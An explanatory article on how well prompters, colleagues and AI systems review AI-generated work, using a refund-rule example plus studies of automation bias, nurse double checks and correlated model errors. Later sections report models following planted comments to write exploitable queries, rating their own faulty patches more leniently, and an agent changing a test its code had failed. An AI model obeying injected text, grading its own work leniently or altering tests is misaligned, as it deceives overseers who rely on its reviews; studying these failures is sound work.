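The fifth problem, in the programming language C, gave mixed results. When the researchers pooled all five problems and allowed for participants' experience, the difference fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.056), which isn't surprising with so few people.

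The participants' confidence matters more for review. On every problem, people with the assistant rated their answers as more secure, on average, than people without it. Participants whose encryption code was insecure rated it 3.5 on average with the assistant and 2.0 without. People who gave insecure answers also trusted the assistant more than those who gave secure ones.

A prompter can state the right requirement and still miss a fault in the output. One participant asked for a function that opens a file, then added an instruction not to open anything outside the permitted folder. The assistant returned code that checked whether the file's path began with the folder's name. A path can begin that way and still lead elsewhere, but the participant accepted the code. Another participant wrote tests for a signing function and submitted the function when it passed, although it was insecure.

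Ghanem takes the experiment as evidence that prompters lose their independence. He thinks the participants adopted the assistant's assumptions as they read its output, and so began to miss the faults it tended to make. That is plausible, but the experiment doesn't establish it, because nobody else reviewed the same code. Someone with the same training who hadn't prompted the assistant might have overlooked the folder problem too. The group without the assistant can't provide that comparison, because they wrote their own solutions and never saw the assistant's.

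Perry and colleagues also found that steering can help or hurt. In 87% of the secure answers, the participant had substantially changed the assistant's code, which suggests they drew on their own knowledge. But when participants reused the assistant's earlier output as a new prompt, they sometimes copied or magnified its security problems.

Codex was far weaker than the coding agents of 2026, so the rates of insecure code are mainly of historical interest. The overconfidence seems to have persisted. In *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage* (2026), participants completed two programming tasks that required security libraries, some with an AI assistant and some without. They knew that the researchers would check their solutions for security. None of the solutions was fully secure, yet most participants were confident in theirs. On one task, three people without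 the assistant and one with it recognised that their code was insecure. On the other, five without it and two with it did.

People in that study also overestimated the code they wrote by hand, which makes it harder to blame the AI, or the act of prompting, for their misplaced confidence. They may simply not have known what secure code required, in which case they would probably have missed the same problems in anyone's work.

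Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026) studied checking outside the laboratory in *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*, a survey of 1,503 people representative of the US population. Awareness of AI mistakes was high, and many respondents said they checked output, for instance by comparing it with other online sources. A survey of this kind can't measure how many mistakes they caught.

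No published experiment seems to compare prompters directly with other reviewers. Such an experiment would give the same AI-generated outputs to the people who requested them and to equally skilled people who didn't, then count the errors each group missed. Until someone runs one, the size of the prompter's disadvantage has to be inferred from studies of essays, logic problems and overconfident programmers.

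### What happens when the prompter tries again

An AI system can produce another version in minutes, so a prompter who dislikes the first result can easily ask for more. Suppose that 30% of outputs are faulty, and that the prompter misses 20% of the faulty ones, never rejects a good one, and keeps trying until they accept an output. For 1,000 tasks, the attempts go as follows.

| Attempt | Tasks tried | Good and accepted | Faulty and accepted | Faulty and sent back |
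|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 700 | 60 | 240 |
| 2 | 240 | 168 | 14.4 | 57.6 |
| 3 | 57.6 | 40.3 | 3.5 | 13.8 |
| All attempts | – | 921 | 79 | – |

In the end, 7.9% of the accepted outputs are faulty. If f is the share of outputs that are faulty and m is the prompter's miss rate, the general formula is

faulty share of accepted outputs = fm / (1 − f + fm)

which gives 0.06 / 0.76 here. The prompter's review is clearly worth having, since 30% would have been faulty without it. But the result stays at 7.9% however patient the prompter is. Each new attempt has the same chance of producing a fault that the prompter overlooks.

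Rereading the accepted outputs doesn't help either if the prompter applies the same judgement, because the prompter used that judgement to accept the 79 faulty ones. A second reader who also misses 20% of faulty outputs, but independently of the prompter, would leave only about 16 of the 79. The faulty share would fall to about 1.7% (0.012 / 0.712).

Both figures are extremes. Some misses are lapses of attention, and a prompter who rereads the work the next morning may well catch those. If half of the misses were lapses and rereading caught 80% of those lapses, the faulty share would fall to 4.9%. A second reader may share some of the prompter's beliefs. If that reader missed half of the faults the prompter passed, the faulty share would be 4.1%.

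The calculation understates the risk of retrying because it treats every task as equally difficult. If the agent instead gets 15% of outputs wrong on four-fifths of the tasks and 90% wrong on the remaining fifth, the average error rate is still 30%. Assume the prompter still misses 20% of faults on every task. Among outputs that the prompter accepts at the first attempt, 7.9% are faulty, as before. The figure rises to 23% at the second attempt, 49% at the third and 61% at the fourth. By then nearly all the remaining tasks are ones the agent can't do well, and an output the prompter accepts is more likely to be faulty than correct. Over all attempts, 15.6% of accepted outputs are faulty, about twice the share in the simple case.

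In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) studied this effect with automated tests in place of a person. They had various AI models write at least 50 solutions, usually 200 or more, to each of a collection of small programming problems. They accepted solutions that passed a basic set of tests, then used a much larger set to check which of these were correct. Weaker models produced more wrong solutions that passed the basic tests, and some could not match a single attempt by a strong model no matter how many times they tried.

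The researchers also scored the results, giving one point for a correct solution and subtracting a penalty for a faulty one that was accepted. The best number of attempts was often below ten, even though the score ignored computing time. When the penalty for a fault was larger than the reward for success, it was sometimes best not to use a weak model at all. The models in the study are now old, and people don't check work the way tests do. However, the argument requires only that tasks vary in difficulty and that the checker sometimes accepts faulty work.

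*Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) similarly found that automatic marking accepted mathematics solutions that failed when people checked them by hand. The gap between automatic and manual marking remained however many solutions the researchers generated, and it was wider on harder problems.

Repeated correction also seems to be a warning sign in real projects. Yoshioka and colleagues found that each additional reviewer comment was associated with 2.8% lower odds of an agent's pull request being merged, but 2.7% higher odds for a human's. They suggest that heavy review activity on an agent's pull request may reflect how much correction it needed.

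Retrying is worst when the prompter holds a mistaken belief, because the prompter then rejects good outputs. In one attempt out of five, for example, the agent might consult the shop's published terms and correctly count the 30 days from delivery. The developer takes this for an error and asks again until the agent counts from purchase, so every version the developer accepts has the wrong starting date.

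### Six hard cases

*A Faceted Proposal for Transparent Attribution of AI-Assisted Text Production* (Xexéo, 2026) proposes labelling how a text was generated separately from how it was checked. The levels of generation include a simple prompt, a detailed prompt and an iterative conversation. The levels of checking place "full human review" below "multi-stage or independent validation", which can mean several reviewers, a subject expert or an independent check of the claims. Xexéo labels his own article as the product of a conversation with AI and claims full human review for it, not the higher level. Recording the two separately makes sense, but how a text was generated does affect how much the prompter's own review is worth.

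Suppose a developer writes a one-line prompt, "overhaul our refund system", and returns in the evening, after the AI has worked alone for hours, to several thousand lines of code. The developer made almost none of the decisions in the code, so they are close to being an outsider and probably feel little ownership of it. The argument for the prompter's independence is most convincing in this case. But the developer now has to understand a large system that they didn't watch taking shape, and may catch very little. Even a one-line prompt can also introduce a false belief that affects all the work that follows, as the words "within 30 days" did.

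If the developer writes a detailed specification, with three pages that fix the starting date, the time zone and the treatment of public holidays, the agent has much less to guess. Its errors also become easier to spot because the developer can compare the code with explicit requirements. However, the developer has now made more of the decisions, and the ownership studies suggest that the result will feel more like their own. When checking those decisions, the developer is in much the same position as a programmer who reviews their own work. Comparing the code with the specification won't reveal an error in the specification itself, such as "30 days from purchase", which is precise but wrong.

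When a prompter rejects nine versions and accepts the tenth, the rejections are evidence that the agent does the task badly, though they can also look like a sign of high standards. In the example with easy and hard tasks, around 64% of outputs accepted on the tenth attempt would be faulty, even though the prompter checks the tenth as carefully as the first. Real prompters may do better, because they can explain what was wrong each time, or worse, because by then they are tired and want to finish.

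Some prompters lack the expertise to check the output. The shop's marketing manager, for example, asks for the refund rule but can't read code. The manager will miss technical faults from any source, and has no particular bias towards the agent's. Perry and colleagues found some sign of this lack of expertise in the encryption problem, where participants without security experience copied 22.4% of the assistant's outputs into their solutions, compared with 9.2% for those who had it. The gap was wider in the database problem (25.3% against 6.7%), but there was almost none in two of the others. One participant said of an unfamiliar programming language, "I trusted the machine to know more than I did". The manager can still try out the finished shop as a customer would, and may know the refund terms better than any programmer.

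The prompter may be passing on a task that someone else wrote. Suppose the head of customer service mistakenly writes "refunds within 30 days of purchase" in a request, and a developer pastes it into the agent. A developer who knows the published terms could spot the error, so prompting the agent doesn't in itself rule out a useful check of the specification. But a developer who treats the request as an order rather than something to question will compare the code with the request and find that it matches.

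Self-review does not protect against a prompter who acts in bad faith. A developer who wants the shop to send refunds to their own bank account will approve code that does so. Skill and fresh eyes don't help, because the reviewer has noticed the fault and wants to keep it. The developer doesn't even have to ask for anything improper, since they can generate versions until one happens to contain a weakness they can use, and accept that one. The record would then show an innocent request and what looked like an honest mistake in review. Separation of duties exists for such cases, and it would still be needed even if honest prompters were shown to review well.

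### Which faults the prompter can catch

Except in the last row, the table assumes that the prompter is honest and reads the output. Its judgements follow from the arguments and experiments above, not from direct measurements of prompters.

| Type of fault | In the refund example | What the prompter's review can catch |
|---|---|---|
| The agent departs from something the prompter asked for | The code allows 13 days instead of 30 | Most cases, if the prompter can read the code or try it out |
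| The agent departs from an instruction that the prompter wasn't thinking about | The code uses the server's time zone | Probably about as many as another reader with the same skills and instructions |
| The agent makes a technical error outside the prompter's expertise | The refund form lets an attacker read the customer database | Few, and the prompter may be confident that there are none |
| The request is incomplete and the agent guesses differently from what the prompter meant | The code counts from dispatch | More than another reader could, because the prompter knows what they meant |
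| The request rests on the prompter's own mistaken belief | The code counts from purchase | Almost none, and the prompter may reject a correct version |
| The request rests on someone else's mistaken belief | The developer pastes in a colleague's wrong rule | Some, if the prompter knows the facts and feels free to question the request |
| The prompter has already overlooked the fault once | The developer rereads the rule before release | Lapses of attention, but not misunderstandings |
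| The prompter wants the fault to be there | Refunds go to the developer's bank account | None |

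## When a second person's review is independent

When the colleague returns from holiday, the shop again has a reviewer who didn't request the refund rule. The colleague doesn't share the developer's mistaken belief about when the 30 days start, so they could catch the one fault that the developer almost certainly can't. But they had the same chance the first time and approved the rule after reading only the agent's summary.

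A second person can pick up the author's mistake from the review itself, or miss it because they aren't looking very hard. Most of the evidence comes from nurses, pilots and radiologists, who have worked with second checks or automated advice for much longer than software teams have worked with coding agents.

### Hearing the answer first

Many hospitals require two nurses to check a medicine before a patient receives it. In an independent double check, each nurse separately confirms details such as the drug and the dose. In a "primed" check, the first nurse says something that may influence the second, for instance by announcing the dose and asking whether it looks right.

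Westbrook and colleagues (2021), in *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors*, had observers follow 298 nurses at a children's hospital as they gave 5,140 doses. A reviewer who didn't know which doses had been double-checked then compared the observations with the patients' records to find errors. Hospital policy required a double check for 3,563 of the doses, and the nurses nearly always brought in a second person for these. But 92.5% of them got a primed check, in which the second person started with a hint, and only 36 doses, or 1.0%, got an independent check. The other 6.5% got an incomplete check or none.

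Double-checking made no clear difference to errors where policy required it. The odds of an error were 11% lower with a double check (odds ratio 0.89), but the plausible range ran from 35% lower to 21% higher. The range is wide partly because few doses went without a full check, so the study doesn't rule out a modest benefit from primed checks. It provides almost no evidence about independent checks, because 36 doses are too few to judge.

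When policy didn't require a second check but a nurse asked for one anyway, the odds of an error were 29% lower. A nurse who asks probably has a particular doubt to resolve. More careful nurses may also be more likely to ask.

Trials in simulated wards are somewhat more favourable to second checks. *A randomized controlled trial on the effect of a double check* (Douglass, Elder and Watson, 2018) found that two nurses detected more errors than one. NursingCenter's (2019) summary of thirteen studies reports that double checks were better at catching a wrong vial. They also caught more errors in weight-based doses, but that difference wasn't statistically significant.

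A nurse can spot a wrong vial by reading the label, even if a colleague has just announced what it contains. But they have to redo the calculation to find a wrong dose, and nurses seem to skip this step often. *Nurses' Adherence to Double‐Checking*, a systematic review, describes a study on wards at a British children's hospital in which nurses double-checked 11 of 15 steps at least 90% of the time, but independently calculated the dose in fewer than a third of cases. Similarly, the colleague who reads "30-day refund window" and nods would find the fault only by working out for themselves when a customer's 30 days end.

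The medical evidence is thin for such a common practice. *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors*, another systematic review, found only thirteen studies of widely varying quality, ten of them observational. Experts recommend independence as the key to a good double check, but *Is independent double-checking superior to single-checking in medication administration error detection* (2026), a randomised simulation trial, noted at the outset that no empirical evidence supported this advice.

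### When the verdict comes from a machine

A software reviewer's first hint about whether a change is sound usually comes from a machine. Before reading any code, the reviewer may see the agent's description of the change, a row of passed tests and an AI reviewer's comment that it found no problems. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking. Researchers distinguish omission errors, in which people overlook a problem because the machine didn't report it, from commission errors, in which they follow the machine despite contradictory information.

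In *Automation*, Skitka reports a series of experiments on this for NASA. In one, 80 students operated a simple flight simulator. Half had an automated aid that announced events and recommended responses. The researchers told them that the aid was sometimes wrong and that the gauges and the map never were. The aid failed to announce six events. On average, students with the aid missed 2.44 of these events, and students without it missed 0.18.

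The aid also gave six wrong instructions, and the students followed 3.92 of them on average. Those who felt the aid let them off-load responsibility made more errors of both kinds. Even so, the students with the aid responded correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for those without it, so removing it would have made their work worse overall.

In the next experiment, Skitka tested whether a second person helps by comparing 48 students who worked alone with 48 two-person crews. In each crew, one student flew and the other helped watch for events while solving multiplication problems, which stood in for a co-pilot's other duties. On average, participants missed 1.85 of the six unannounced events and followed 3.25 of the six wrong instructions. Having a second crew member made no significant difference to either figure.

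If the two members of a crew had each watched as well as the average participant and had missed events independently, the crew as a whole would have missed only about 0.6 of the six. An improvement that large would very probably have shown up with 48 crews on each side. We can't tell from the experiment whether the co-pilots overlooked the same things as the pilots or simply watched less closely because someone else was watching.

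In a companion study, Kathleen Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested real pilots in a simulator at NASA's Ames Research Center and also found automation bias. Every crew had two members, so the study couldn't show whether two pilots resist the bias better than one.

Skitka's team also tried to reduce the bias. Telling participants that they must verify the aid's instructions had no significant effect, and neither did displaying the word "Verify" next to each instruction. Explaining automation bias to them reduced commission errors from 3.84 with ordinary training to 2.59, but it did not reduce omission errors. A more specific instruction may work better. When researchers added a line to a hospital checklist telling nurses to check the patient's identification, detection of identification errors rose by 65 percentage points. On this evidence, "check the start date against the published terms"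 is likely to help a reviewer more than "review carefully".

It is less clear why people follow wrong instructions. They might fail to look at the other information, or look at it and trust the machine more. Skitka asked 70 students to imagine an aircraft with engine trouble, where the computer indicates a fault in one engine and the gauges indicate a fault in the other. When the students knew how reliable each source was, they mostly followed the more reliable one and showed no overall preference for the computer. Skitka concludes that people make commission errors because they don't check the other information before they act. If so, putting the published terms next to the agent's code would solve much of the problem.

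A later study of radiologists suggests this is too optimistic. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was an AI system. Twelve of the suggestions were wrong. When a suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience rated about 80% of the images correctly. When it was wrong, the figure fell to about 20% for the least experienced, 25% for the moderately experienced and 46% for the most experienced.

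These radiologists had the evidence on the screen, but a mammogram needs interpretation, and a suggestion can influence what a reader sees in it. Reviewing code probably needs interpretation only some of the time. The start date of a refund window is plain once someone looks for it, while assessing the security of a payment form takes judgement. The study used invented suggestions instead of a working AI system, so better models don't make its result obsolete, though radiologists may since have become more or less trusting of such suggestions.

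### Relying on the other person

People who share a job often put in less effort than they would alone, which psychologists call social loafing. Skitka cites an experiment in which people made more than twice as many errors at spotting brief flashes on a screen when they worked in groups of three as when they worked alone. A reviewer who knows that a colleague has approved a change, or will look at it next, may also put in less effort.

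When two reviewers rely on each other, they can cancel the benefit of a second check. Suppose a reviewer misses 30% of faults when working alone, but 55% when counting on a partner. Even if the two partners' misses are independent, both will miss 0.55 × 0.55, or about 30%, of the faults, which is no better than one reviewer working alone.

An earlier approval can also weaken the second review if the second reviewer treats it as evidence that the work is sound. Their attention then drops most for the faults that the first reviewer missed, which are the ones that still need finding. *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking* gives some support for this, since nurses in one of its studies were more likely to double-check when they had less confidence in their colleagues. That study relied on nurses' own reports of what they did, so it doesn't show how many errors they missed because they trusted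 a colleague.

The same review also reports that junior nurses were reluctant to challenge senior ones. If the developer decides whether the colleague is promoted, the colleague may notice the wrong start date and say nothing, or raise it once and accept a weak answer. The colleague is then less independent by the statistical definition, even though they saw the fault, because they let the developer's faults pass more often than comparable faults from someone who has no power over them.

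A reviewer who lacks time or expertise misses more faults, whoever made them. Lack of time can also make reviewers less independent, because the quickest way to review a long change is to rely on the author's explanation. Of 48 nurses in one survey in the review, 83% saw staff shortages and a high workload as barriers to double-checking, and 85% said the same of disturbances and interruptions.

### Where the second opinion comes from

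Suppose the colleague has plenty of time, knows the programming language well and isn't afraid of the developer. They ask the developer what the rule is supposed to do, and the developer says refunds are open for 30 days from purchase. The colleague then reads every line of the code and finds that it does that. They may well spot the time-zone error, but not the wrong start date, because they are checking the code against the developer's statement, which itself needs checking.

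This can happen without a conversation. The colleague may read the developer's request in the pull request description or in a ticket the developer wrote. The colleague learns nothing from these documents that the developer didn't already believe, even though they look like independent sources.

The colleague may also hand the review to an AI system. In *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026) examined 75,800 reviews of papers submitted to ICLR 2026, a large machine-learning conference. A detection tool had classified 21% of the reviews as AI-generated. The conference allowed reviewers to use AI, and each paper still had several reviewers on record.

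AI reviewers also assessed 60 of the papers. The scores of different AI reviewers correlated at 0.49 with one another, but at only 0.15 with the scores of human reviewers. Agreement on scores doesn't prove that AI reviewers overlook the same faults. But if the developer and the colleague both ask the same AI system to look for problems, the second review probably adds much less than a reader would expect from seeing two names on the record. It may add least if that system also wrote the code, since AI models can share errors.

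### Deciding before seeing the verdict

If an earlier verdict influences reviewers, they can be asked to reach their own first. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested this and two related designs with 199 people who chose food substitutions with help from a simulated AI. In one design, participants had to choose before the AI's recommendation appeared. In another they had to wait for the recommendation, and in the third they had to ask for it. Compared with showing the recommendation and an explanation right away, the three designs reduced how often participants followed wrong advice. The comparison doesn't show how much deciding first contributed on its own. Participants also gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most, so a team that adopts one should expect complaints.

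*DOCUEVAL* (Zhang, Lu and Zhu, 2025) describes document-evaluation software that requires reviewers to complete their own evaluation before they can see the AI's. The tool then displays the two side by side, marks the differences and links each of the AI's claims to a passage in the document. The paper demonstrates the tool on a single research article and doesn't test whether reviewers find more faults this way.

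The order might matter because, in the logic puzzles described earlier, people seemed to examine an argument more strictly when they already disagreed with its conclusion. A reviewer who has written down "7 April" will probably look hard at code that closes the refund window on 31 March, while one who has written nothing down may accept the date.

The same strictness could lead reviewers to defend a wrong first answer. In the puzzle experiment, people also rejected some of their own correct arguments. Deciding first makes reviewers less likely to repeat the AI's mistakes, but may also make them slower to learn from the AI when it is right.

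Deciding on an answer before seeing the AI's is also much harder for a large piece of work than for a multiple-choice question. A reviewer can't write several thousand lines of code before reading the agent's version, but they can write down a few results that correct code must produce. For a report, they can write down the main facts they expect to find and where those facts should come from.

### Five conditions

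The evidence supports five conditions for an independent review that is worth having, some more firmly than others.

| Condition | What happens without it | Support |
|---|---|---|
| The reviewer has their own access to the requirement and its sources | They compare the output with the prompter's version of the requirement | Mainly logical: a check can't reveal a fault in the standard that it uses |
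| They record a judgement before seeing the AI's verdict or another person's approval | They ask whether the answer looks reasonable instead of working it out | Experiments on automated advice; little direct evidence on reviews of long documents or code |
| They are free to refuse | They notice faults and let them pass | Nurses' own accounts of working with seniors |
| They have the competence to find the faults | They can't recognise a fault, and follow wrong advice more often | The radiology experiment, in which experience helped but didn't remove the problem |
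| They have enough time | They skip the steps that take effort or fall back on the summary | Observations and surveys of nurses |

Access to the requirement, an early judgement and freedom to refuse mainly help the reviewer avoid repeating the author's mistakes, while competence and time mainly help them find more faults in anyone's work.

The prompter can meet some of these conditions. A developer can look up the published terms, write down the expected dates and spend an hour on the review. But they are unlikely to look up a point they feel certain about. The colleague has an advantage here, provided nobody briefs them first.

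### What a reviewer loses without context

Reviewers still need some knowledge of how the work came about, because it can help them find faults. A colleague who hasn't seen the project's standing instructions has no reason to object to UTC, which is a sensible choice for many programs. The developer may know that the payment provider rejects certain refunds, or that an odd-looking line protects old orders. The conversation with the agent may show that it changed a test that its code had failed.

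The earlier example with 100 faulty outputs can illustrate the trade-off. In 80, the agent departed from the specification, and the other 20 rest on the prompter's mistaken beliefs. Suppose a reviewer with full context misses 20% of the agent's errors, and one without it misses 40%. Suppose also that a reviewer who starts from the published terms spots half of the mistaken beliefs, but one who hears the prompter's account first spots none.

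| What the reviewer sees | Agent's slips missed | Mistaken beliefs missed | Total missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The prompter's account and all the context from the start | 16 | 20 | 36 |
| Only the published terms and the output | 32 | 10 | 42 |
| The published terms first, then the context | 16 | 10 | 26 |

With these invented numbers, withholding context from the reviewer does more harm than good, but the result depends on the mix of faults. If 40 of the 100 outputs rested on mistaken beliefs, a reviewer with full context would miss 52 and one without it would miss 44. Withholding context is therefore a greater risk for a team whose requests are usually sound than for one that often misunderstands what its customers need.

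Under staged disclosure (the last row of the table), the reviewer first forms a judgement from the requirement and its sources, and only then sees the assessments made by the prompter and the AI systems. In the example, this combines the strengths of the other two arrangements.

The calculation makes the demanding assumption that the reviewer will maintain a valid objection after hearing the developer's explanation. Some won't, especially if the developer is senior or sounds certain. A written judgement helps because the reviewer has to give a reason for withdrawing it, and other people can see that reason. It helps less if the reviewer has something to lose by disagreeing.

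### The refund rule, reviewed in stages

For the refund rule, staged disclosure might work as follows.

1. The colleague learns that the change concerns the refund window. They get the shop's published terms and the project's standing instructions, but not the developer's prompt, the agent's summary or any earlier review.
2. They write down what should happen in a few cases. A customer who buys a kettle on 1 March and receives it on 8 March can return it until 7 April. A Californian who buys a kettle and collects it on 1 March can return it until the end of 31 March, so a request at six in the evening that day is in time.
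3. They run these cases and read the code. Both cases fail. The first closes a week too early because the code counts from purchase. The second involves no delivery delay, so its failure points to the time zone.
4. They read the prompt, the conversation, the agent's summary and its tests, and go through the differences with the developer.

The standing instructions come first because they are part of the requirement and the developer's misunderstanding doesn't affect them. The agent's tests come last because they contain the agent's idea of the right answers.

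In the last stage, the developer may well say, "But it's 30 days from purchase." Without notes, the colleague could easily assume that their own memory was wrong. With the expected date and the published terms at hand, they can settle the matter by reading the relevant sentence together. The developer's conversation with the agent might even show that the agent once counted from delivery and that the developer told it to change this.

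The colleague may also learn from the context that the objection was wrong. For example, the shop may have approved new terms that take effect next month and do count from purchase. The colleague then withdraws the objection, records why, and asks whether the new rule should apply to orders customers have already placed. Perhaps neither of them would have thought of that question if the colleague had started from the developer's account.

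The procedure controls what the colleague learns during the review, but not what they already believe. If they attended the same briefing that gave the developer the wrong date, they may confidently write down that date too, so they should take the date from the published terms rather than from memory.

Staged disclosure also takes time. The double checks that Westbrook and colleagues observed took 6.4 minutes each, or 107 hours for every 1,000 doses, and almost none of them were independent. Working out expected results before reading the code would often take longer. A shop could reasonably reserve the full procedure for changes that affect money, safety or promises to customers. For a small change, the colleague could write down one expected result before opening the summary. The expected result for one delivery date would have been enough to expose the wrong start date in the refund rule.

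## When an AI system reviews AI output

The shop may not have time for a careful review by the colleague. An AI system could read the whole refund rule and the project's standing instructions in minutes, and it wouldn't hesitate to contradict a senior programmer. But it may also miss what the coding agent missed, and how likely this is depends partly on which system the shop uses.

The developer can ask the agent that wrote the rule to review it in the same conversation, or ask the same model in a new conversation. They can also ask another model from the same AI company, or a model from a different company.

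| Reviewer | What it no longer shares with the generator | What it still shares |
|---|---|---|
| Same model, same conversation | Nothing | The model, its training, the conversation, the instructions and the developer's request |
| Same model, new conversation | The conversation, including the generator's explanations | The model and its training, and whatever instructions and request the developer passes on |
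| Another model, same company | The exact model | Much of the training data and method, perhaps a common base model, and the same request |
| Model from another company | The first company's private data and training methods | Much of the public training data, sometimes a common ancestor, and the same request |

Ghanem calls these shared influences the "generative substrate". He divides them into six kinds, including training data, model lineage, tools and context, and whatever the check compares the output with. In his view, a reviewer made by a different company is only weak evidence of independence. Companies train on much of the same public text and code, and may start from the same published model or train on another model's output.

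Models that share a name can also be less alike than the name suggests. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) sorts AI reviewers in a similar way, but it treats a base model, which has had only its first round of training, and its further-trained version as separate families because they often behave very differently.

Without the shop's terms, none of the four reviewers can tell that the refund rule's start date is wrong, because changing the model doesn't supply the missing document.

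### Asking in the same conversation

In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI models judge their own work more leniently when the conversation shows that they produced it. The researchers used ten models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. In one format, the model wrote a patch (a proposed change to the code) and rated it in the same response. In another, the patch appeared as the model's previous reply, and the user then asked for a rating. For comparison, the user presented the patch in a new conversation.

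They tested judgements of correctness on problems from SWE-bench, a collection of real issues from open-source projects, with tests that show whether a patch solves each issue. They chose problems that a weaker model had failed to solve, so faulty patches would be reasonably common. The models rated each patch from 0 to 10.

The researchers measured how well the ratings separated working patches from faulty ones using AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen working patch gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen faulty one. A score of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is no better than chance. When GPT-5 rated its own patches, it scored 0.99 in a new conversation, 0.92 when the patch was its previous reply and 0.89 when it wrote and rated the patch in one response. It therefore rated the faulty patch higher in about 1% of such pairs in a new conversation, but in 8% to 11% in the conversation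 where it wrote them. This was mainly because it gave its faulty patches higher ratings in that conversation, while its ratings of working patches changed less.

The layout of the conversation doesn't fully explain this. When Claude Sonnet 4 rated GPT-5's patches in conversations that presented them as its own, the figure stayed at 0.99. The effect was strongest when a model had actually written what it was rating. A team that tests its AI reviewer only on code the reviewer didn't write could therefore miss the problem.

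The researchers also tested whether models would approve insecure pull requests. They planted comments in the projects' code that looked like a maintainer's notes and asked for something unsafe, such as a database query that an attacker could exploit. They kept the patches in which the model had followed the planted comment, then asked it whether to approve the change. In one setting, the model was five times as likely to approve when the conversation presented the patch as the model's own. Five times a very low rate is still low, so the ratio alone doesn't show how many insecure patches would be approved.

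In new conversations, a model's average score for the patch usually moved by less than half a point out of ten, whether the prompt attributed the patch to the model itself, to another model or to nobody. More reasoning before the rating didn't consistently help. A developer who wants a stricter review should therefore open a new conversation rather than ask the agent in the old one to imagine that a stranger wrote the code.

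Khullar and colleagues used short exchanges, and they note that the effect may differ in long sessions where an agent takes many steps. They also used models from 2025 or earlier, and newer models may show more or less of the bias. Starting a new conversation takes so little effort that a team can do it without waiting to find out.

### What a new conversation removes

A smaller experiment found a less clear advantage. *Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) describes a test in which 150 errors were inserted into 30 pieces of work, including code, technical documents and presentation scripts. An AI system then looked for the errors under four conditions. The F1 scores combine the share of errors the reviewer found with the share of its reports that were correct.

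| Review | F1 score |
|---|---|
| One review in the original conversation | 27.1% |
| A second review in the original conversation | 21.7% |
| A review by a helper agent that knew the context | 23.8% |
| A review in a new conversation | 28.6% |

Review in a new conversation clearly did better than a second review in the old one. But its lead over a single review in the old conversation could easily be due to chance (p = 0.26), and its lead over the helper agent fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.057). An earlier version of the paper reported advantages over both, based on the first of three runs.

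The two experiments don't necessarily conflict. Song inserted the errors rather than having the model review its own, while Khullar and colleagues measured bias in how a model judges its own faulty work. Song's experiment suggests that a developer who has already asked the agent to check its work gains little by asking again in the same session.

In *COWRITER*, Amar, Lieber and colleagues (2026) describe a writing tool with a built-in reviewer agent that reads the current document and the user's stated goal but not the chat. They consider its feedback independent of the writing process, but a user who states a mistaken goal still passes the mistake on to the reviewer. The agent can also check claims against the source documents, which probably matters more because the user didn't write those documents. A study with 14 participants compared the whole tool with a plainer one, so it can't show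 what the reviewer added.

A new conversation doesn't change what the model learned in training. Suppose the agent used UTC because most of the code it learned from does. The same model, reviewing the code in a new conversation, will probably accept UTC too unless its instructions mention local time.

### Do different models make the same mistakes?

If the model itself is the problem, a different model can review the output. How much this helps depends on whether different models make mistakes on the same tasks.

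Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, developed a measure of this for multiple-choice questions. They call it CAPA, for chance-adjusted probabilistic agreement. Two accurate models will often give the same answer simply because both are right, so the measure subtracts the agreement that one would expect from independent models with the same accuracy:

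CAPA = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Suppose two models each answer 80% of four-option questions correctly. If they were independent, both would be right on 64% of the questions and both wrong on 4%. They would pick the same wrong option on a third of that 4%, so their expected agreement is 64% + 1.3% = 65.3%. If they actually agree on 80% of the questions, CAPA is (80 − 65.3) / (100 − 65.3), or about 0.42. A value of 0 means the models agree no more often than independent ones would, and 1 is the maximum. The full version uses the probability each model gives to every option, not just its top choice.

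CAPA compares two models that do the same job, while the coincident-failure ratio measures how often a reviewer misses a particular author's faults. To connect the two, Goel and colleagues had nine AI judges mark other models' written answers as right or wrong without an answer key. The judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, with an average correlation of 0.84.

Part of that correlation arises because more accurate models deserve higher marks and also tend to resemble the judges more. After the researchers allowed for accuracy, the correlations fell but remained for every judge, ranging from 0.35 to 0.65. For example, a large Qwen model marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers as correct, but only 67% of a large Llama model's. The Llama model had scored higher on the multiple-choice version of the questions, 51% to 41%.

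The researchers then compared 130 models, matching each with models of similar accuracy from other companies. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. Their mistakes were only slightly more alike on harder questions, so difficulty doesn't seem to be the main reason. If the trend has continued, choosing a reviewer model from another company offers less protection than it used to, and the least among the strongest models.

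The evidence is limited because the study tested models from early 2025 or before on four-option questions, which people rarely give to coding agents. The study also can't show that similarity causes the favourable marks, because nobody yet knows how to make a model less similar to another without also making it worse.

### Forty-eight programs by coding agents

Ron and colleagues studied shared mistakes in code by repeating Knight and Leveson's missile-interceptor experiment with coding agents in place of students. They combined five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages (Python, Rust and Pascal) into 69 configurations, and gave each configuration one attempt at the original specification. As in 1986, a program had to pass 200 tests to be included, and 48 did. Twelve of the other attempts produced no usable program, five crashed and four gave a wrong answer.

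The main test again used a million random inputs, and 27 of the 48 programs never failed on any of them. Two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, 3.7 times the roughly 115 expected if they had failed independently.

That ratio probably understates the dependence. The worst program failed on 10,469 inputs, more than all the others combined, and a program that fails so often will coincide with others by chance. Going by the failure counts, it accounts for about 85 of the 115 joint failures expected by chance. Without it, chance would produce around 30, but the remaining programs failed together on at least 419 inputs.

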